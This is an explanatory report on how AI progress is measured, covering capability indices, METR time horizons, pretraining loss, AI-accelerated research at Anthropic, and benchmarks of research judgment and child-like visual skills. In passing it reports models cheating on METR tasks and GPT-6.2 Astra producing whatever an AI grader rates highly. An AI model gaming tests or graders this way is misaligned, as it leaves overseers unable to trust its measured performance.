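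Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared the index with three other measures. The index, the time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks all sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Developers made several changes in those months, including doing more reinforcement learning and using more computing power for each answer. The fourth measure, a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, and the model cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on that kind of work.

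Lewis thinks the measures that agree may share a distortion. Around 2024, benchmark makers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Scores on these tests climb about 1.5 times as steeply with capability as scores on the older ones. METR's suite is divided in a similar way, because roughly the easiest quarter of its tasks are single actions and most of the rest need a chain of them. Small improvements at each step have a larger effect over a chain. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 36% of the time. Steady progress would therefore seem to speed up as models moved from single actions to chains, and the models' raw scores do start rising faster at about that point.

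Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. WeirdML cannot settle the question because it is a single benchmark with no seam, so it should show no bend under either explanation. The seam may well account for part of the 2024 acceleration. But most people want agents to complete chains of steps, so a faster rise on such tasks is a real gain for them.

The time horizons also don't show that the growth rate has kept rising since 2024. METR's doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days on the January 2026 suite, and the November estimate from Kinniment and colleagues was about 110 days (3.6 months). The two estimates used different tasks, so the difference between them isn't evidence of a slowdown either. Growth seems to have shifted once, from a slower steady rate to a faster one.

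Revenue is a different kind of measure, with real units and a real zero. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the first part of 2026. Todd explains this apparent acceleration by Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about 10 times a year and OpenAI 3 to 4 times. If one firm earns 9 and triples every year while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.7 times in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.9 in the third, although neither firm has sped up. An average over many developers' models could mislead in the same way.

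### The fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, does not depend on any benchmark. It is the average of −ln(p) over unseen text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of its models on a held-out part of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Over the three models, p, the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token, rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These differences look small compared with the change in what the models could do. Pachocki, who wrote the post, expects more new capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

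*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Much of that ratio comes from slow progress in the earlier period. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other. At the first line's rate, a drop of that size would take about three and a half years. Loss then hardly changed until GPT-5.2. This fits press reports, cited in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (December 2024), that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with large training runs. So the bend in 2026 partly reflects the end of this slow period.

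There are doubts about the measurement too. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for it. If it packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and the figures would understate progress around 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. thezvi doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. Equal drops in loss also don't mean equal gains in capability. No one knows the lowest possible loss on this text, and OpenAI expects that near that floor, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger leaps in capability.

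Loss does not measure capability gains made after pretraining, which can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

This weakens the reply to Lewis. The ECI and the time horizons began to rise faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. The loss began to fall quickly in early 2026, but METR's doubling time did not clearly shorten then. The measures seem to reflect two separate changes, first in what developers did after pretraining and later in pretraining itself. Anthropic's benchmark scores also began to rise faster around October 2025, which gives some support for the second change.

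### More computing, or AI doing research

Developers have spent more on computing every year. If computing grows at a constant rate, it helps explain steady growth in capability, but it cannot by itself explain an acceleration. Capability would grow at a faster rate only if the growth of computing sped up or something else changed.

OpenAI attributes its 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a more detailed version of this account, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing capacity that was already available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar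 terms. gw considers this the best explanation so far, but not a certain one. If it is right, the fast decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence for the rival explanation, that AI is speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Its staff also saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

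METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, that last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR warned that overfitting to benchmarks, or unusually slow growth in the earlier period, could have inflated its estimate (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

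The shape of the trend is also debatable. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit the data quite well. The jump might come from one unusually large model, so the steeper slope matters more for the future. On this reading, the slope did increase, but by less than METR's headline figure suggests.

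METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, so it did not see this as a cause of the acceleration. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasoned that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted so long. METR's best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

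That 80% is a shaky judgment. METR had no decisive evidence, Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and AI systems had yet to carry out major model-training work independently. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. He defended the redactions partly by arguing that publishing the causes would help other developers go faster. METR's report is therefore fairly good evidence that one company sped up on well-specified tasks, but the public evidence it provides about the causes is much weaker.

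A public test from a few months earlier had weaker results. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated that human contributors spend around $2,500 for each percent. Two older models made no gain distinguishable from random noise. But the test used agents working alone on a heavily optimised problem, while Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, which can save them a great deal of time even if it contributes no good ideas.

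### How forecasts of the pace have fared

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast of the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the longest time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

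In November, the longest horizon METR reported for a public model on its new tasks was 27 hours. So far, the January median looks very good and the correction looks much too fast. The comparison is inexact because METR had changed the tasks, and its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated cheating. But a careful forecaster had raised their estimate fourfold because of a single measurement with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

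Some recent forecasts have underestimated the pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Older forecasts often expected progress too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997.

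The boldest current forecasts assume that growth will keep accelerating as better models do more of the research. thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times in eleven weeks.

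## The breadth of AI abilities compared with adults

Time horizons and capability indices summarize a model's ability in one number, so they don't show how many different things it can do. Breadth is the range of abilities in which a system reaches a stated level, such as that of an educated adult. A system has an uneven profile, which researchers often call jaggedness, if it is strong in some abilities but weak in others that accompany them in people. Everyone is better at some things than at others, but an accountant who can explain the tax code can also remember the next day which client they met. A language model may explain the tax code just as well but start its next conversation with no memory of the last one, unless its developers have added some form of memory.

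### Why one test predicts another in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even those with little in common. Later researchers found the same for almost every pair of mental tests. They often estimate that a single statistical quantity, called the general factor or g, accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people's scores across a varied set of tests.

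A person's score on one test is a useful guide to their score on another. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.5. People who score two standard deviations above average on the first (the top 2 or 3%) will on average score one standard deviation above average on the second, which is better than about 84% of people. An employer who sees an excellent maths result can reasonably expect decent reading, though there will be plenty of exceptions.

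Psychologists disagree about why these correlations exist. They may have a common cause in the brain, or skills may help each other grow, as when reading builds vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Neither explanation necessarily applies to language models. A developer can use a lot of computing power to train a model to program and almost none to train it in another skill that every human programmer has.

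AI models' scores on different tests also correlate, and the Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this. But much of the correlation exists because newer and larger models beat older and smaller ones at nearly everything. The correlation helps predict which of two models will do better on a new test, but not how either will compare with people.

### A score for ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to score AI across the whole range of human mental abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow to some extent. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in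 the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the tests that psychologists give to people. Their framework specifies many small tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone can check by hand whether a model can do them. Each of the ten areas is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI.

| Area | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
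|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
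| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled in about two and a half years, but very unevenly. Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained, and three areas did not change. GPT-5 scores full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination found in people only after something like a brain injury. Some patients with severe amnesia, for example, keep their vocabulary and old skills but cannot remember a conversation from that morning.

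These scores are now old. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November 2026, still used the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, although developers had released much stronger models by then. The score of 57 is for GPT-5 and does not apply to the models of late 2026.

The total also depends on decisions that the psychological theory doesn't settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with taking its areas from a source that AI researchers cannot revise to suit themselves, but notes that the weights, the rule for combining the areas and the conditions for testing memory are still discretionary. The definition also doesn't make clear whether an ability counts if a model shows it only when prompted.

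Physical skill is a good example of how much the weights matter. Hendrycks and colleagues left it out on purpose, because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors and motors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half the weight in its generality score to sensorimotor ability:

generality = 0.5 × (average of the cognitive scores) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

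A system with perfect cognitive scores and no physical skill would get 50% on this formula, while Hendrycks and colleagues could give it 100%. Both scores are valid because they measure different things. Somebody hiring a bookkeeper would want to weight physical skill differently from somebody hiring a nurse.

### How an average hides a zero

Take two invented assistants, each scored from 0 to 100 on five abilities.

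| Ability | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 95 | 60 |
| Writing | 95 | 60 |
| Mathematics | 90 | 60 |
| Reasoning | 80 | 60 |
| Remembering from week to week | 0 | 60 |
| Ordinary average | 72 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 60 |

A clinic wants an assistant to follow patients over several months. Assistant A has the higher average score, but it would ask for each patient's history again at every appointment and never notice that a cough had been getting worse since spring. Assistant B is mediocre at everything but could probably do the job. If the clinic only wanted letters put into plain English, one at a time, A would be clearly better and its zero for memory wouldn't matter.

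A single zero score makes the geometric mean zero. That is a better warning for the clinic, but far too harsh if the job is rewriting letters. Researchers who use this kind of average often replace zeros with a small number. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research skill, uses 0.01 in one of its measures. Doing the same to GPT-5's ten scores gives 39% instead of 57%. Using 0.001 would give 31%. There is no good reason to prefer either small number, and the profile of ten scores is more useful than any total.

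An AI system that scores zero on an ability can also sometimes work around the gap. For example, an agent can write notes to a file and read them the next day, which might let Assistant A manage the clinic's patients tolerably well. Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid tasks that a model can solve with such workarounds, because they want to test for the ability itself. The clinic would care only about whether the workaround was reliable.

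### Choosing experiments

Research judgment, which researchers often call taste, is the ability to decide which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. It complicates any claim about the breadth of AI abilities because the late-2026 results seem to conflict. Models appear to have overtaken experts on one test but barely beat a coin toss on another.

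TasteVal tests the experimental part of this judgment. Its eight tasks are problems in AI research, such as curating training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test only describes experiments in words, so that its programming skill doesn't affect the result. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 (a chip used for training AI) and reports the results. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

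Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours, then gave them all the same limits and coding agent. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, while GPT-4's was 0.03. The multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before that. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt, and a human cost $9,123.

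However, the quality of the final result, ignoring how much computing the model used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration. Scores often improve slowly late in a long attempt, so a slightly better researcher can pass the expert's final score many hours earlier. The same runs can therefore support a claim of rapid acceleration if one measures hours saved, or of steady growth if one measures quality.

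The transcripts also show some weaknesses in the models. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, whereas the people who made the strongest human attempts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none that introduced a component missing from the published literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so this finding reflects how little invention the tasks required more than a gap between models and people.

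For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made a "messy" version, in which the model could not see its score or learn how the scoring worked. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so a fair comparison would probably give the models higher multipliers.

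### Judging proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals without running any experiments. No objective score settles which proposal is better, so the benchmark uses the opinions of experienced safety researchers as the right answers.

Getting usable opinions was difficult. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and researchers rated them from 1 to 5. Before any discussion, their preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Four researchers then discussed each set of proposals in pairs and revised their scores. Some had disagreed about which techniques would work, while others had misread the text. Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart. On the remaining 92 pairs, they estimated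 that humans agreed 77% of the time.

The best model on TASTE, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, but on only 48% with little reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Sarah Wang's November rerun of the benchmark, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, found two other new models near chance.

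Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials. So Fable 5 may be only slightly better than chance, and a score a little below 50% doesn't show that a model's judgment is systematically wrong. The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to explain by chance. But that gap was measured on pairs about which researchers had strong views, and the 53% figure suggests that two experts would often disagree about an ordinary pair of proposals.

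There is some evidence that models are poor at this particular format. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When two proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one stuck to the question.

### Why the results can all be true

TasteVal and TASTE test different abilities. In TasteVal, the problem is fixed, scoring usually takes under ten minutes, and a bad idea wastes only a few hours of computing, so the model can try something, check its score and try again. In TASTE, the model gets one guess, and the right answer is what a group of people would think. A model may therefore be worse than experts at recognising a good proposal but faster at finding a good method through trial and error.

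Two projects from the same Anthropic fellowship, both published in August 2026, had contrasting results. In one, models scored close to chance on TASTE. In the other, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to reduce ten known faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents could see whether a method worked because public benchmarks measure each fault. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had practised on.

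Other tests fit the same pattern. In METR's November 2026 update, models did worse on open-ended tasks that included designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading scholar. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

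*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals matched the communities' broad directions fairly well, but matched their concrete approaches far less well. This is weaker evidence about the proposals' quality, because researchers don't always publish the best available idea, and an excellent proposal would score badly if nobody else had thought of it.

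The best models seem to choose experiments at least as well as strong experts when someone has set the problem and there is a good way to score the results. There is much less evidence that they can choose the problem themselves. This matters for forecasts of AI research because a company gains little from getting ten times better at answering the wrong question. However, choosing problems may matter less once experiments become very cheap, since a laboratory could then try more of them.

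### How much automatic checking explains

The usual explanation for AI's uneven abilities is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. A computer cannot check, for example, a research proposal whose value will be clear only in five years.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) observed in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that after reinforcement learning became standard, models improved most where answers are easy to verify. The best score on the FrontierMath problems rose from about 10% to 25% within 2025, largely without bigger training runs. Epoch AI likewise warned that it found acceleration mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

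User complaints suggest the same pattern. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. The model also seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, as one would expect if graders had shaped its training. This is weak evidence on its own, since it consists of one blogger's impression and other users' reactions.

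But how easily a skill can be checked automatically does not explain every score. A program can check in a second whether a model remembers yesterday's list of words, yet GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories. This is because of their design. A standard language model's internal numbers stay fixed after training, so nothing it reads in a conversation changes them. GPT-5 also got full marks for reading and writing, although good writing is hard to check automatically. Pretraining on an enormous amount of text better explains that score.

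AI performance also varies widely across checkable tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* describes 1,125 questions drawn from real research projects. GPT-5 scored 0.85 at planning how to synthesise a molecule but only 0.23 at working out a molecule's structure from its magnetic resonance spectrum. Both tasks belong to chemistry, but a chemist who knew only the first score would probably have greatly overestimated the second.

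TasteVal's messy tasks are perhaps the most interesting evidence against the strong version of the claim that progress depends on a visible score. If that version were true, newer models should have had a much smaller lead when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score. But Opus 5.0's multiplier was about eight times that of Opus 4.5 with the score visible and about nine times with it hidden. In the messy version, the models had to build their own tests, and Opus 5.0 built better ones, often from public data that resembled what it predicted the hidden test would contain. Four tasks and two models are too few to settle the matter, but the results suggest that some of the skill carries over to work without a score.

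One of the benchmark's authors is more cautious in an online discussion of *TASTE*. The author says it is unclear whether training a model to do well on one hard-to-check research test would help with others, and that models would probably be much stronger already if that were easy.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks in general, not just METR's, favour clear-cut tasks that a program can score. If so, nobody has good records of progress on work that is harder to define and score, and part of the apparent unevenness in AI abilities may reflect what researchers can measure. Automatic checking seems a good explanation for where models have improved fastest since 2024, but a poor one for their overall pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

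### Predicting a skill that nobody has tested

Users can't test a model on everything, so they guess what it can do from the answers they have seen. Somebody who watches a model solve a calculus problem will probably trust it to calculate a percentage. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this way of predicting one answer from another the "human generalization function". They showed participants whether an answer to one question was right, then asked what they expected on a different question. They collected nearly 19,000 judgments across 79 tasks from two large collections of benchmarks.

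People's guesses about what the models could do were consistent enough for software to predict, but they were often wrong. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

People can see more errors from a stronger model than from a weaker one if they give it harder questions. In an invented example, a weak model gets half of all questions right, but its failures are so obvious that people give it only the easy ones, and it gets 95% of those right. A stronger model gets 80% of all questions right. People are impressed by its answers to difficult questions, so they give it nearly everything that looks related, and it gets 85% of those questions right. The stronger model is better on every kind of question, but its users see 15 errors in every 100 answers instead of 5.

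The models in that study are long out of date, but the mechanism depends on people applying to AI the expectations they have of other people. Such guesses are reasonable about people because of the general factor. TasteVal's result is easy to overgeneralize in the same way. Hall and Myers refer to it as a finding about AI's ability to direct its own research, although Jaffe and Sherburn gave every model its research problem. Models did much worse in Hall and Myers's own test, which required them to find a question.

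A more systematic approach is to compare what each task demands with a profile of the model's abilities. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) defined 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of particular fields, and had a language model rate how much each benchmark question demands on every scale. They then used the results of 15 models to find how high a demand each model could usually meet.

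Suppose a question about a contract requires level 3 in logic, level 2 in legal knowledge and level 4 in noticing missing information. A model with levels of 5, 5 and 2 has an average of 4, above the question's average of 3, but it will probably fail because it won't notice that a page of the contract is missing. Predictions of whether a model would succeed were better when they used all the required levels than when they used the wording of the questions, particularly for tasks and benchmarks that the predictor had not seen before.

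This method improves on guessing from a total score, and it directly addresses the problem of the hidden zero. Its main weakness is that somebody has to think of the right scales. If a model's failures depend on something that no scale describes, the profile will look fine and the prediction will be wrong. The method also learns from questions with known answers, so it is of little use for predicting how well a model would choose a research problem, where even experts disagree about which answer is right.

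## Whether a model can be given a child's age

People often describe AI progress as a child growing up. The best-known version comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It compares GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-schooler. Aschenbrenner argued that another jump of about the same size was likely by 2027, but admitted that GPT-4 was better than smart high-schoolers at some tasks and unable to do others.

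If the comparison is true, it gives readers far more information than a test score would. A reader who hears "smart high-schooler" will assume that the system can also count a stack of boxes and read a metro map, because any smart high-schooler can.

### Mental age and the order it assumes

The idea that one age can summarise many skills comes from early intelligence testing. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon published a set of short tasks for finding pupils who needed extra help at school. Their 1908 version grouped the tasks by the age at which most children could do them. Five-year-olds, for example, had to copy a square and count four coins. A child's mental age is the age at which the average child does equally well on the test.

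Under the scoring rule of 1911, the examiner found the highest age for which the child passed every task, then added a fifth of a year for each task passed above that age. A child who passed everything up to age 6, three tasks for age 7 and one for age 8 had a mental age of 6.8. The first intelligence quotients were mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so an eight-year-old with a mental age of 10 scored 125.

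Assigning a mental age works only if children acquire abilities in roughly the same order. If they do, a mental age of 6.8 is a good guide to which tasks a child can and can't do. Examiners still rely on this order when they skip the easiest questions for an older child and give full credit for them.

The assumption is easy to test. If AI models follow the same order as children, a model that passes a late task should also pass the earlier ones. The ages in the table are rough and the results are invented, though the model's pattern resembles what researchers found in early 2026.

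| Milestone | Rough age | Typical child | Uneven child | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees one toy added to a group and picks the picture showing the same change to other toys | 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Predicts where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were out | 4 to 5 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Follows one line through a tangle to its end | 6 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Reads a short story and retells the plot | 8 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
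| Solves an equation with one unknown | 12 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

A violation is a pair of tasks in which someone fails the earlier one and passes the later one. The typical child has none. The uneven child has one, which is not unusual, since real children don't follow the order exactly. The model has five, because it fails the first task but passes three later ones, and fails the third but passes two later ones. With three passes and two failures, the maximum is six, and passes scattered at random would give three on average.

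All three have the same total score, but only the typical child has a clear mental age, of about 6. The model's mental age is also 6 if judged by its total score, but 12 if judged by the hardest task it passed. The 1911 rule can't give it an age, because it failed the task for the youngest children.

### BabyVision in January 2026

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built *BabyVision*, a benchmark of this early kind of ability. They took about 100 example puzzles from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development, then searched the internet for similar images. Annotators wrote the questions, and two experts had to agree on every answer. The 388 questions they kept cover 22 types of task, such as spotting the odd one out, tracing lines, counting stacked blocks and continuing a pattern. Answering them requires very little language or general knowledge.

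Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all 388 questions and got 94.1% right. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Yet Gemini 3 Pro had scored 92.8% on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with images from 30 disciplines. It would be very unusual for a person to do so well on MMMU and so badly on the 388 questions.

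Eighty children also took part, twenty each aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. They answered only 20 of the questions, in one 45-minute class period. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, the three-year-olds averaged about 40%, the six-year-olds about 65% and the twelve-year-olds about 88%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 45% on the same 20 questions. Its score is a fifth of the way from the three-year-olds' average to the six-year-olds', which would give it a mental age of about 3.6 years on this test. GPT-5.2 scored about 20%, below the youngest group.

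These ages are very imprecise. On a 20-question test, each question is worth five percentage points, so Gemini beat the three-year-olds by about one question and trailed the six-year-olds by about four. All the children came from one school. Chen and colleagues describe the tasks as ones that three-year-olds can solve effortlessly, but the three-year-olds they tested got most of them wrong.

The comparison with adults is firmer, and it shows that the order of difficulty differs between models and people. Adults scored lowest on unfolding a cube (77.8%) and made no mistakes when counting stacked blocks, while Gemini did better at unfolding cubes (41.7%) than at counting blocks (20.5%). Gemini's scores also differed widely between closely related tasks. It scored 83.3% on one kind of line-following puzzle and 13.2% on another, where adults scored 100% and 89.5%. Giving Gemini a single age for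 "visual tracking" would therefore have been misleading, and giving the whole model one would have been more so.

### Six months later

Those scores are badly out of date. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports July results for models that could write and run Python code while answering. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% on BabyVision, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Moonshot's Kimi K3 85.7%. Developers have since released stronger models, including one from October described in the Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so the best score today is probably higher and may match the adults'.

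Taken literally, the ages mean the best model went from under 4 to at least 12 in half a year, but much of that growth came from using code. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, which describes an earlier model, compares five models with and without Python. Kimi K2.6 rose from 39.8% to 68.5% when it could use code, and the other four gained between 4 and 30.5 points. The best score among the five was 51.6% without code, barely above January's best, and 80.2% with code. The 80.2% is the fairer baseline for July's 90.5%.

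The children and adults had no such help, and no child took the full benchmark, so a score of 90.5% can't be matched to an age. The score also doesn't show that models now see as well as adults in general. On PerceptionBench, Moonshot AI's private test of basic visual perception, the best of the same models scored only 59.7% in July. That test has no published human score, so people might score about the same, but this seems unlikely for a test of basic perception.

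The order in which models improved is more informative than the ages. Models could answer college-level questions long before they could reliably trace a line. Children learn to trace a line about fifteen years before they can answer such questions.

### Visual analogies

*KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) tests a different early skill, seeing how one object changes and applying the same change to another. A picture might show a toy turning upside down, or two toys becoming three. The person or model says what kind of thing changed, then how it changed, and then picks which of three pictures shows the same change to a new object. Guessing at the last step would be right a third of the time.

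The researchers tested 42 children aged 3 to 5, who did ten trials each, and 250 adults. The strongest model, OpenAI's o1, did worse than the children when the change involved number or reflection. All four models usually recognised what kind of thing had changed, and some were better than the children at naming changes in colour and rotation. But the models got worse at each later step, whereas adults were nearly perfect throughout.

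These results are also old, since o1 came out in December 2024, and we can learn little from them about what models can do now. But they include some of the better evidence for the developmental comparison. o1 generally made more errors on the same kinds of change that children did, and adults took longer on those too. Colour and size were easy, while number and rotation were harder. Yiu and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean models and children work in the same way.

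Tan and colleagues found something similar in a broader comparison, *DevBench* (2024). They gave vision-language models seven language tasks that both children and adults had also done, and compared the patterns of answers instead of the total scores. Models that did better on a task also tended to have more humanlike patterns of answers. In the one model they followed through training, the pattern moved closer to that of adults.

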